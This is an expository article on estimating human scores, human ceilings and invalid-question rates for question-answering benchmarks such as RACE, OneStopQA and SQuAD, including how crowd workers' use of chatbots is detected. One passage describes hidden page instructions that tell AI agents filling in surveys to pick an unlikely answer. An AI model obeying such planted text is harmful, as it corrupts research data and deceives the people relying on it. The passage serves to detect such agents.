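# Estimating human ceilings and invalid-question rates for question-answering benchmarks

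## What a human score on a question-answering test tells us

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers. Researchers put the questions to a computer program, now nearly always a language model, and count how often its answers match the recorded ones. Esposito and Zhang note in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that these scores appear in press releases and regulatory filings, and that people use them to rank competing systems.

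In a reading-comprehension benchmark, each question comes with a passage, and a competent reader should be able to work out the answer from the passage alone. Other benchmarks have no passages and test knowledge or calculation. Some tests are multiple-choice. In free-answer tests, the person or program writes a few words or marks them in the passage. The answer that the dataset counts as correct is the gold answer, and the full set of gold answers is the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions on which a person or program gives the gold answer. Blind guessing among four options gives about 25% accuracy, which is called the chance level, so a score on a four-option test is evidence of ability only if it is above that level.

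*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the standard reading tests for machines, a dataset of the same name built from English exams that teachers in China had written for students aged 12 to 18. It has 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, each with four options. One of the simplest questions is based on the sentence "The park is open from 8 am to 5 pm." It asks how many hours the park is open each day, and the options are eight, nine, ten and eleven. Anyone who can do the subtraction will agree that the answer is nine.

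Now suppose a teacher adds the sentence "On Sundays it closes at 3 pm" to the passage and changes the question to how many hours a day the park is open at the weekend. The options are seven, eight, nine and ten. Seven is right for Sunday and nine for Saturday. If the teacher was thinking of Saturday, the answer key has nine, and a student who picks seven loses the mark despite having read the passage just as well as one who picks nine. The question is invalid because it has more than one correct answer. Questions with no correct answer or a wrong gold answer are also invalid.

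Real benchmarks contain many ambiguous questions. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, give an example from Natural Questions, a dataset of queries that people typed into a search engine. One user asked what year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The gold answers are 1960 and 1980, when the men won at ice hockey, so a system gets no credit for answering 1998 or 2018, when the women won. The query doesn't rule out field hockey either.

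### Two human figures for one test

An accuracy of 44% on a test like RACE is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do, so Lai and colleagues reported two human figures beside the machine scores. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform (here Amazon Mechanical Turk), answered a sample of the questions and got 73.3% right. The second figure, labeled "ceiling performance", is 94.5%, the share of questions that the researchers judged valid when they checked them by hand. It is an estimate of what a reader who made no mistakes would score, not a score that anyone achieved.

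Lai and colleagues preferred the higher number. Their abstract compares the best models of the day, at 43%, with a human ceiling that they round to 95%. They distrusted the lower number because they could not be sure that every worker had read the long passages carefully. The workers scored 85.1% on the middle-school questions and only 69.4% on the high-school ones, while the ceiling hardly moved (95.4% and 94.2%). That drop is consistent with careless reading, but high-school questions are also harder, and careful readers may still get some of them wrong. We cannot tell from these scores alone whether carelessness or difficulty caused the drop.

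In 2017 the choice between the two numbers mattered little because the best model scored far below both, but it began to matter as models improved. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies* (2018) reports a model score of 63.8% and labels the Mechanical Turk score "Human performance" without further comment. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) measured RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, at 82.9%. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (Anthropic, March 2024) reports 92.9% for Claude 3 Opus on the high-school part of the test.

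| Model (year of the report) | Questions | Model | Crowd workers, 2017 | Ceiling, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention Reader (2017) | All of RACE | 44.1% | 73.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT with reading strategies (2018) | All of RACE | 63.8% | 73.3% | 94.5% |
| RoBERTa Large (2020) | All of RACE | 82.9% | 73.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | High-school part | 92.9% | 69.4% | 94.2% |

RoBERTa scores nearly ten points above the crowd workers and nearly twelve below the ceiling. Someone could therefore cite Lai and colleagues to claim either that machines now read better than people or that they still have a good way to go.

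The public ranking of systems on RACE uses the crowd workers' score, not the ceiling, as its human baseline. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that baseline in 21st place, almost 20 points behind the best system. It must be the crowd workers' score, because a system almost 20 points above the 94.5% ceiling would score over 100%. The best system was still below the ceiling.

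### Three meanings of "human performance"

Human scores can be hard to interpret, partly because researchers use one phrase for three different quantities: what typical people score, what careful or expert people score, and the highest score the answer key allows.

The score of typical people is the one to use for judging whether ordinary people can do the task and whether a machine does it as well as they do. This score is a human accuracy, the share of questions on which people give the gold answer under stated conditions, which include who the people are. Crowd workers are the usual choice, mostly because they are easy to reach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions and tools as the AI system.

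The schooling requirement is important to that proposal. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that a baseline drawn from all ages and health conditions would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which makes "human level" easier for a machine to reach. The same paper objects to the idea of a standard human capability, since people differ from one another and the differences vary by ability. A typical score is therefore always the score of a particular group, and a model that beats it has beaten that group at the level of effort its members put in.

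IBM matched its chess computer Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, and its Watson system against the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Tedeschi and colleagues contrast these matches with language benchmarks, where researchers often estimate the human baseline vaguely and then treat it as a level that systems need to beat. Scores from careful or expert people show whether a system still has room to improve, since it can outscore distracted workers and still be much less skilled than a careful reader.

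On RACE, careful readers score much higher than typical ones. Berzak and colleagues repeated the crowd-worker experiment on an online platform and got between 74% and 75%, close to the 2017 result. They then gave some of the same questions to 12 people in a laboratory, who got 84.7%. All 12 were undergraduates or postgraduates, so their schooling may explain the gain as much as the setting does. Either way, people can do better on these questions than the crowd workers did.

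The human ceiling is an estimate of the highest score that a careful, competent reader could reach on the dataset, given its flawed questions. It shows how much room is left on the test. If 60 of a test's 1,000 gold answers are wrong, a perfect reader misses those 60 and scores 94%. A model that scores 97% must then have matched the answer key on at least 30 questions where the key is wrong. It may have seen the answers during training, picked up the habits of the people who wrote the test, or guessed luckily. Better reading cannot explain those matches, so a higher score above the ceiling is no longer evidence of the skill the test is meant to measure.

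Ceilings are also estimates, and they depend on who checks the questions and by what rule. Berzak and colleagues estimated RACE's ceiling at 88.8%, almost six points below the 2017 figure. They estimated a ceiling of 97.9% for OneStopQA, their own reading test, which controls the wording of the options much more closely.

The same model score can be judged differently against each of the three quantities. A model that gets 80% on RACE scores higher than the crowd workers, so "human-level" is a fair description by that comparison. But it scores lower than the laboratory readers and, by the 2020 estimate, could still gain about nine points, so the description is wrong by the other two.

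### Why the distinction matters in 2026

When models scored 44%, a few bad questions and an unreliable human baseline mattered little. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of question contributors report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that leading models now score above 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When a model misses only one question in twenty, it matters a great deal whether those misses are its own mistakes or errors in the answer key.

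When a person's answer is marked wrong, the error is often in the answer key. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used benchmarks that found invalid-question rates, the share of questions that a stated checking rule marks as invalid, from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes how benchmark builders copy wrong answers from older datasets, which they reuse to save on human labeling.

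Harder tests also contain wrong reference answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled Humanity's Last Exam from expert-written questions because models were scoring near the top of older benchmarks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, 16 of which had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who made no mistakes would score about 84% on those 99 questions.

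*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such flaws can move a model's score. The team asked physicists to review the physics questions in the same exam that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. After the physicists excluded the flawed questions and the team corrected the grading, the model's average score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on 116. The model had about 95 correct answers before the audit and 91 after it, so the score rose mainly because the audit removed questions the model had been failing. Since the physicists reviewed only failures, they would have missed any question where the model matched a wrong gold answer, and the corrected score may be somewhat too high. Even so, the original 47.3% badly understated how much physics the model could do.

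In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 gave no human score, and only one of the others mentioned a time limit for the people who answered. To find out how much such details matter, they gave people 960 of these questions under several viewing conditions, with the answer options cut to two so that chance was 50%. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 scored higher than the first group and only 6 scored higher than the second. Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard for comparing people with models, but they decline to call its 81% a ceiling because participants could not zoom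 in on small details.

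## Collecting answers from crowd workers and laboratory participants

Anyone measuring human accuracy must first decide practical details such as who takes part, what they earn and whether they can look back at the passage. Some of these choices change the score by ten points or more, which is about the gap between the crowd workers and RoBERTa on RACE.

### Decisions before the first answer

Researchers usually recruit participants online or for a laboratory. Platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which caters to academic researchers, supply hundreds of people cheaply, but nobody watches them work. Researchers can watch participants in a laboratory, but those participants tend to be students. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 360 people who read news articles in laboratories in the Boston area and Haifa. Their average age was 22.8, and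 80% had a tie to a university. RACE has a further mismatch, because its exams were meant for Chinese teenagers and neither of the two teams that measured human accuracy on it recruited any.

Platforms let researchers screen people before a test by country, language and approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. For their study of picture questions, Kang and colleagues admitted only fluent English speakers in the United States who were working on a computer. Of the 188 people who passed, 35 did not go on to the test. Eight did not consent, two reported a color-vision or eye condition, and 25 could not fit the outline of a credit card on their screens, a step that let the team show every picture at a known physical size. Screening that relies on self-reports can admit people who do not meet the criteria. The eye-tracking team wanted native speakers who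 had learned English by age four and had spent most of their lives in an English-speaking country, but their final 360 participants include seven who learned it later and eleven who had spent less than half their lives in such a country.

Easy practice questions at the start teach the task and give the researcher a reason to drop anyone who fails them. Catch questions, also called attention checks, sit among the real questions and have an answer that is obvious to anyone paying attention. Kang and colleagues put one in each of eight blocks and accepted people who failed no more than two. Of the 100 people in their main online group, 84 passed all eight. These checks identify people who click at random, but they work less well against people who skim, because someone can pass every check and still spend only ten seconds on a long passage.

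A flat fee per task rewards speed. Lai and colleagues paid $1.00 for each high-school passage from RACE (about 350 words on average), with five questions to answer and five labels to assign. To earn $15 an hour, a worker would have had to finish all of this in four minutes. A bonus for each correct answer gives workers a reason to read more carefully.

A time limit makes it harder to look up answers, but it also penalizes slow readers. The eye-tracking study set no limit on reading, and faster readers understood the texts as well as slower ones. The readers chose their own speeds, though, so we cannot tell how they would have done under a time limit.

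Leaving the passage on the screen while participants answer is closer to a language model's situation, since the model has the whole passage available when it answers. It also lets participants check each option against the text. If the passage disappears before the question comes up, the score also measures memory.

The number of people who should answer each question depends on what the researcher wants to know. One answer per question is enough for an average, and a fixed budget is better spent on more questions than on more answers to each. Researchers need several answers per question to find out which questions people get wrong or to take a majority vote. Kang and colleagues collected four to nine answers to every question in each viewing condition. This let them see, for example, that all five people who knew one picture question beforehand and took their time got it right, while only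 one in six did after a glimpse.

Finally, the researcher decides whose answers to exclude, and this can bias the score upward. Suppose 100 people take a test. Eighty read carefully and average 85%, ten try hard but read poorly and average 60%, and ten click at random and average 25%. The overall average is 76.5%. Excluding the random clickers raises it to 82.2%, which is fair, since their answers don't measure reading ability. But if the practice questions also screen out the ten poor readers, the average rises to 85%, and the last increase of about three points comes from excluding people who tried. Excluding them is a mistake if the aim is to learn how typical people do, but it matters less if the aim is to learn how well a careful reader can do.

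Exclusions are safest when the reason is unrelated to ability. The eye-tracking team dropped people who did not finish, mostly because the equipment had failed to track their eyes. Kang and colleagues dropped one person whose median response time was 0.1 seconds, compared with 1.8 to 8.6 seconds for everyone else. That person scored 30%, where guessing would give 25%, and including those answers would have lowered the group's average by only about half a point. They also rejected 33 of the 153 people who started the online study for not finishing within 140 minutes. This time limit is harder to judge, because some of those people may have been slow rather than careless.

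### Two crowd tests on RACE

Lai and colleagues sampled 100 passages, half from the middle-school exams and half from the high-school ones, each with five questions. Two Mechanical Turk workers answered all the questions on each passage, which gave 1,000 answers to 500 questions. Only "master" workers, a status that Amazon gives to people with a strong record, could take part. They also had to label the kind of reasoning each question required, from matching words to combining several sentences. Workers earned $0.70 per middle-school passage and $1.00 per high-school passage, for a total of $170. Lai and colleagues mention no practice questions, bonus or time limit.

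The workers' overall score of 73.3% is consistent with weighting their 69.4% on the high-school questions three times as heavily as their 85.1% on the middle-school ones, which roughly matches the mix of passages in the full dataset. A plain average would be 77.3%. A single human score for RACE therefore depends partly on the proportion of hard questions.

Three years later Berzak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Prolific with more safeguards. They used 1,296 items, each a question paired with a passage. Half came from RACE and half from OneStopQA, whose passages are paragraphs from *Guardian* articles. The OneStopQA half paired each of 324 questions once with the original paragraph and once with a simplified version.

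Each worker answered six questions. The first two were easy practice questions, and the team discarded the answers of anyone who missed either one. The other four were real questions, two from each dataset. Workers could see the passage while answering, earned a bonus for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The team collected answers until three valid workers had answered each item.

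That design needs 3,888 answers, or 972 people giving four each. The paper reports "792 per experiment", which must be a slip. The team ran three experiments of the same size (answering, guessing without the passage, and judging whether each question had a single right answer), and its stated total of 2,916 participants is three times 972.

The workers scored 74.8% on RACE and 80.7% on OneStopQA. The paper's text gives the RACE score as 74.3%, but its table gives 74.8%. The table is probably right, because weighting its middle-school and high-school scores by the number of each kind of question in RACE's test set gives 74.8%.

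With the added safeguards, workers scored 85.8% on the middle-school questions and 70.3% on the high-school ones, each within a point of the 2017 score. Because the scores were so close despite a different platform, pay scheme and screening, about 74% is a dependable figure for what paid online workers scored on RACE in those years. Either the workers were already trying in 2017, or practice questions and a small bonus are not enough to make people read carefully.

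### The same questions in a laboratory

Berzak and colleagues suspected that even screened and well-motivated crowd workers do not always pay attention, so they gave 432 of the same items to 12 students in a laboratory, with one student answering each item. Each student answered 36 items, half from each dataset, and never saw the same RACE article or OneStopQA paragraph twice. The students scored 84.7% on RACE and 95.3% on OneStopQA, 10 and 15 points above the crowd workers.

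The guessing experiment allows a rough estimate of how much carelessness would produce those gaps. Prolific workers who saw only the question and its options, without the passage, got 39.3% right on RACE and 31.9% on OneStopQA. The estimate assumes that every answer in the crowd test came either from someone who read as well as the students or from someone who skipped the passage and guessed. Skipping the passage then lowers accuracy on RACE by 45.4 points, so a shortfall of 9.9 points means that workers skipped it about 22% of the time. The same calculation gives 23% for OneStopQA.

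The two datasets yield nearly the same estimate, which is encouraging, but the students' schooling may explain part of the gap, so the agreement does not prove that a fifth of the crowd's answers were guesses. The margin of error is also sizable because each dataset had only about 216 laboratory answers.

The 2017 test left open whether workers did worse on the high-school questions because they were careless or because the questions were harder. The laboratory scores also help answer this. The students' scores fell by 8.5 points, from 90.7% on the middle-school questions to 82.2% on the high-school ones, while the Prolific workers' scores fell by 15.5 points. About half of the drop therefore remains among supervised readers, so carelessness explains at most part of it. The rest comes from harder questions or from flawed ones, which the validity judges found more often in the high-school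 part.

### Why a laboratory score is not a fixed standard

Participants in the 2025 eye-tracking study scored much lower than 95.3% on the same OneStopQA questions, also in a laboratory with the experimenter in the room, so 95.3% may not be the score that attentive people generally get.

Each of the 360 participants read ten articles, one paragraph at a time, and answered one question after each paragraph. They read at their own pace and pressed a button when they had finished. They then saw the question, followed by its four options, and could not return to the paragraph. Half of the participants also saw the question, without its options, before reading the paragraph. Each question received 20 answers from each group. Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, report 7,890 correct answers out of 9,718 (81.2%) without the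 preview and 8,450 out of 9,720 (86.9%) with it. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, reported similar averages of 81.9% and 86.9% from an earlier stage of the data collection, with 269 participants.

Participants then read two of the articles again, with a different question for each paragraph. On this second reading they scored 84.2% without the preview and 90.6% with it.

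| Test on OneStopQA | People | Passage in view while answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 2020 | 972 crowd workers | Yes | 80.7% |
| Laboratory, 2020 | 12 students | Yes | 95.3% |
| Eye tracking, question after the text | 180 native speakers | No | 81.2% |
| Eye tracking, question before the text | 180 native speakers | No | 86.9% |
| Eye tracking, second reading, question before the text | 180 native speakers | No | 90.6% |

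In 2020, after some training on OneStopQA, RoBERTa answered 86% of these questions correctly. It scored higher than the supervised readers who saw the question last, the same as those who saw it first, and nine points lower than the 12 students.

The missing passage is the most likely reason for the lower scores, since the 12 students could look back at it and the 360 readers could not. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the two groups differed in size and makeup, and the 2020 test used questions from only 20 of the 30 articles. Seeing the question first helped participants answer more questions correctly, even though they spent an average of 23.1 minutes on the articles, against 28.9 minutes for the others.

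Each OneStopQA question has three wrong options. One misreads the sentence that contains the answer, another draws on a different part of the paragraph, and the last has no support in the text. Prolific workers chose these 10.3%, 6.8% and 2.2% of the time. Eye-tracking participants who saw the question only after reading the paragraph chose them 10.3%, 5.8% and 2.7% of the time, and the 12 students chose them 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.5% of the time. So crowd workers who could see the paragraph made about the same mistakes as people who had read it once and could no longer see it. One explanation is that many of the workers read the text once and did not look back, although nobody recorded whether they looked back.

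In the study by Kang and colleagues, results on picture questions also depended on the procedure. The study had 153 participants: 100 online, 20 in person, and 33 more online in a follow-up. The main test had 960 two-option questions, drawn evenly from ten sets of benchmark questions. The online group scored as follows in the four viewing conditions.

| | Question only after the picture | Question before and after the picture |
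|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Picture shown for as long as the person liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Accuracy therefore changed by 14 points even though the questions stayed the same. On individual benchmarks the difference ranged from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a caption fits a picture, to 24.4 on RealWorldQA. Whether seven of the 20 models count as better or worse than people depends on the procedure. Reading the question first raised accuracy by 5.2 points for people who could take their time, close to the 5.7-point gain on OneStopQA, but by only 1.8 points when the picture disappeared after 80 milliseconds.

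The answer format also affected scores. Four of the benchmarks originally had more than two options on at least some questions. When Kang and colleagues restored the original options for 192 of these questions in the follow-up, people scored 16 to 21 points lower. Much of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since guessing gives 50% with two options and about 25% with the original ones. The effects of viewing time and question order remained.

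Three of the benchmarks already had a published human score, and the new results came close to only one of them. For Winoground, another test of matching captions to pictures, the published score is 89.5%, and people in the easiest condition got 87.5%. The corresponding figures are 95.7% and 82.5% for MMVP, and 98.95% and 60.6% for V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures. The new V\* score is not far above guessing. The comparison is approximate, because the published scores cover the whole benchmark in its original format. But a gap of 38 points probably means that the participants could not make out the details on a fixed-size screen, so the 60.6% reflects what they could see at that size rather than their ability to find small objects.

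### Crowd workers who answer with a language model

Both crowd tests on RACE took place before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Anyone who repeats them now has to ask whether the answers come from people or from chatbots.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured suspected language-model use on the two platforms that the RACE tests used. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 people to fill in a short survey about drones and privacy, and recorded every keystroke, copy and paste. They flagged people who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something into every written answer, or who admitted to using a language model. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, though both groups had approval rates above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk workers also had closely related internet addresses,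 a possible sign of coordination. Xu and Malkin could not verify who had really used a model, so these percentages count only suspected users.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for a different kind of cheating, in which an AI agent fills in the whole survey by itself. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they had met in person. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16% of the real people failed them. Five tests worked well, including checks on typing rhythm, questions that AI systems answer too well, and instructions in transparent text that software reads but people do not see.

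Of the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The rate was 6.0% on Prolific, not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms. It was 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, which the team reached through CloudResearch. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so a newcomer can no longer repeat the 2017 test on its original platform.

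If workers copy a model's answers, the benchmark's human score moves toward the model's, which could raise or lower it. If three in ten of the workers on RACE's high-school questions had copied their answers from a model as good as Claude 3 Opus, which got 92.9%, the "human" score would have risen from 69.4% to about 76%.

Xu and Malkin's data suggest the opposite. Their survey included a multiple-choice reading-comprehension question that leading chatbots answered correctly. Only 67.4% of suspected model users got it right, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin suggest that these people used the model for written answers and answered the multiple-choice questions carelessly. By their counts, about 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so the low score may also reflect the poor quality of work on that platform.

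The countermeasures they tested had mixed results. On Prolific, they asked another group of 50 people not to use AI and flagged nobody. This is promising, but the group not given this instruction had only about four suspected users, so the drop could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they tried disabling copy and paste. Suspected use fell to roughly 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were now junk, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Also, 13.7% of the responses came without any keystroke record, which suggests that those workers had switched off the tracking code.

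Many researchers still rely on signs that may mislead them when they try to detect answers written by language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that came from language models. Most of the 44 had expected this, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning or attention checks. When asked how they had spotted the answers, 28 of the 44 cited unusually fast completion. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected model users took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. A filter that removes the fastest workers would therefore miss many suspected model users.

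Chatbot use is especially hard to detect on multiple-choice benchmarks such as RACE, because a worwho consults a chatbot and then clicks an option leaves no pasted text or typing to analyze. The hidden instructions that Zhang and colleagues tested suit this format better. One version, which doesn't depend on typing, tells any software that reads the page to pick an unlikely option. Adding it raised the share of Prolific respondents who failed a test from 2.5% to 6.0%. It may still miss people who read the page themselves and only ask a model for advice.

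One expert with full knowledge of the detection tests built an agent that the team never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so using it would have lost money at October 2026 prices.

Response times can help rule out model use on quick tasks. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people who could look at a picture for as long as they liked typically looked for two or three seconds, which is hardly enough time to take a screenshot and ask a chatbot about it. Response times offer no such protection on a reading test, because people need a minute or more for the passage anyway.

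Supervision avoids most of these problems but costs more. The eye-tracking participants in Boston received $25 for a session that averaged 56 minutes and produced 54 answers on first reading, or about 46 cents per answer, excluding staff and equipment. Lai and colleagues had paid 14 to 20 cents per answer.

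## Scoring people by the same rules as models

The rule researchers use to score people's answers can matter as much as the people they recruit. The 74.8% that Prolific workers got on RACE is an average over individual answers. But three workers answered each question, so the team could instead have scored the majority answer. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, that rule would have given about 84%, nearly the same as the students' average in the laboratory.

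### Average, best and majority scores

The average individual score, such as that 74.8%, estimates how one person drawn from the group would do, so it is the natural figure to compare with the score of a model that answers each question once.

Luck inflates the best individual score, so it overstates what careful people can do. Suppose 12 people answer 36 questions each, as the students did, and each would get 85% right in the long run. The top score will be about 94% on average, even though no one is better than the rest. Researchers can avoid this by picking the best person on half of the questions and reporting that person's score on the other half.

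A more extreme version picks the best answer separately for every question. *Natural Questions*, the paper by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues that introduced the dataset of search queries, criticizes HotpotQA's human upper bound for something close to this. HotpotQA asks questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages, and readers also mark the facts that support their answers. The bound came from four people's markings, with one treated as the human answer and the other three as the key, using whichever arrangement gave the highest score. Kwiatkowski and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a bound. On a four-option test, three people guessing blindly would score 58% under a best-of-three rule, because at least one of them would be right that often.

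A majority vote scores a group as if it were one person who gives the answer most members chose. Suppose three people each get 85% of the questions right and their mistakes are independent, so one person missing a question doesn't change the others' chances of missing it. All three are right 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61.4% of the time. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 32.5% of the time, with the factor of 3 because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 93.9% of the time, almost nine percentage points more than any one member. With five such people, the majority would be right 97.3% of the time.

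On a four-option test, three people can also pick three different answers. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, breaking those ties at random adds about another point.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if independent voters choose between two options and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. So voting lowers the score on a question that fools most readers. For example, three people who each have a 40% chance of getting a two-option question right will produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

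People's mistakes are correlated because several readers tend to miss the same hard or misleading question. Suppose that 10 of every 100 questions have a wrong gold answer that no reader ever picks, and that three people again average 85%. They must then answer about 94% of the other 90 questions correctly. If their mistakes on those 90 are independent, a majority vote corrects nearly all of them but none on the 10 with wrong gold answers, so it scores 89.2%, rather than the 93.9% it would score if all mistakes were independent. Adding more voters could not raise the score above 90%.

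One experiment shows how much smaller the real gain can be. The dataset in *SWAG* (2018) gives the start of a video caption and asks which of four endings is most likely. Five Mechanical Turk workers and the paper's first author, acting as an expert, answered the same 100 questions.

| Who answered | Measured accuracy | Accuracy if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 82.8% | 82.8% |
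| Majority of three workers | 85% | 92.1% |
| Majority of five workers | 88% | 96.1% |
| One expert | 85.0% | |

Voting raised accuracy by two points with three workers and five points with five. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, the gains would have been nine and thirteen points. With only 100 questions, each measured figure could be off by several points, but that probably doesn't explain a shortfall this large. The five workers together also beat the expert, which the SWAG paper interprets as evidence that the dataset's true ceiling is higher than 88%.

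A majority score measures the combined answers of several people, so whether it is a fair comparison depends on the model. On Stanford University's public ranking for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia, every entry in the top ten places is an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models. A human majority is a reasonable match for those. A single model that answers once is better compared with the average individual, because comparing it with a majority overstates people's lead.

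### Keeping the checking votes apart

Benchmark builders also use people's answers to check the questions. They may throw out a question if too few people pick the gold answer, or let the majority decide what the gold answer is. If they then use the same answers to measure human accuracy, the score comes out too high.

Suppose two people answer a four-option test by blind guessing, and the builder keeps a question if at least one of them picks the gold answer, which happens 44% of the time. On the kept questions, their guesses match the gold answer 57% of the time, while two new guessers would get 25%. If the builder kept only the questions that both got right, the first pair would score 100%.

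Letting voters set the answer key has a similar effect. Suppose people split evenly between two equally good answers to a question. If five people vote and the majority choice becomes the gold answer, each of the five agrees with it 69% of the time on average, because each of them helped choose it. A sixth person who didn't vote agrees with it half the time.

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by splitting the votes. Paid crowd workers wrote 4,340 four-option questions on passages from seven sources, including children's stories, magazine articles, graduate admission exams and RACE. The writer's answer was the gold answer. For half of the questions, a reading model tried each one as soon as it was written, and the worker earned a bonus if the model got it wrong.

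Each question received five other votes, all from workers who had correctly answered at least four of five questions on a qualifying exam. About a tenth of their tasks were checks with known answers. Workers earned a bonus for getting at least 80% of these right, and the team barred anyone who got fewer than 60% right.

For each question, the team randomly chose two of the five votes to check the question and used the other three to measure human performance. A question counted as valid if at least one of the two checking votes matched the writer's answer, and as high-agreement if both did. Of the questions, 90.3% were valid and 65.7% were high-agreement. The human score was based on the majority of the other three votes. The model score was an average over eight versions of RoBERTa and a newer language model, DeBERTa, after training on RACE. The last row of the table is the difference between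 the other two.

| Questions | People (majority of three) | Models (average of eight) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid questions | 87.4% | 74.6% | 12.8 points |
| Both checking votes matched the gold answer | 93.1% | 78.2% | 14.9 points |
| Only one checking vote matched | about 72% | about 65% | about 7 points |

The three votes used for scoring were not used to choose the questions, so the 93.1% is not inflated the way the guessers' 57% was. QuALITY, a test with much longer passages, used new annotators to keep question selection separate from scoring.

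Splitting the votes still leaves some selection effects. The high-agreement rule discards flawed questions, but it also discards sound questions that people find hard and keeps sound questions that only models find hard. Some of the widening from 12.8 to 14.9 points may therefore come from choosing questions that suit people. The same effect is clearer on the questions that the reading model had tried, where people were 18.3 points ahead of the eight models, compared with 7.5 points on the ordinary ones.

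The comparison also sets the majority vote of three workers against the average score of single models. If the workers' mistakes were independent, a majority score of 87.4% would imply about 78% for one worker, only three points above the average model. Some mistakes are surely shared, so one worker would probably score between 78% and 87%.

### Answers marked in the passage

Answers that people mark in a passage are harder to score than multiple-choice answers, because two people can mark different words and mean the same thing. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced more than 100,000 questions answered this way, based on Wikipedia paragraphs, and two ways to score the answers. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and both compare an answer with references, which are answers marked by other people that serve as the key.

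Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to a reference. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are also in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are also in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "monsoon trough" and a reader marks "movement of the monsoon trough", the reader's answer has four words after "the" is dropped. Two of them are in the reference, so precision is 50%. Both words of the reference are in the answer, so recall is 100%. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 67%, and exact match is zero. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar test on news articles, compares "1996" with "in 1996" and gives the F1 as 0.5. That must be a mistake, since 0.5 is the precision and F1 is again 0.67.

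The monsoon example comes from Rajpurkar and colleagues, who found that most mismatches between people were of this sort and few were real disagreements. People scored 95.4% F1 when the answer was a person's name and 82.4% when it was a verb phrase. Verb phrases leave more room to choose where the answer starts and ends.

When a question has several references, an answer gets the score of its closest match, so each extra reference is another chance to score. Researchers usually take one of the collected answers as the human answer and compare it with the rest, but they compare a model's answer with all of them, which puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose a question has two equally good wordings, half of all people choose each, and the dataset holds three references. A model that gives either wording matches at least one reference 87.5% of the time. A person whose answer is one of the three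 is compared with only the other two, and matches at least one of them 75% of the time.

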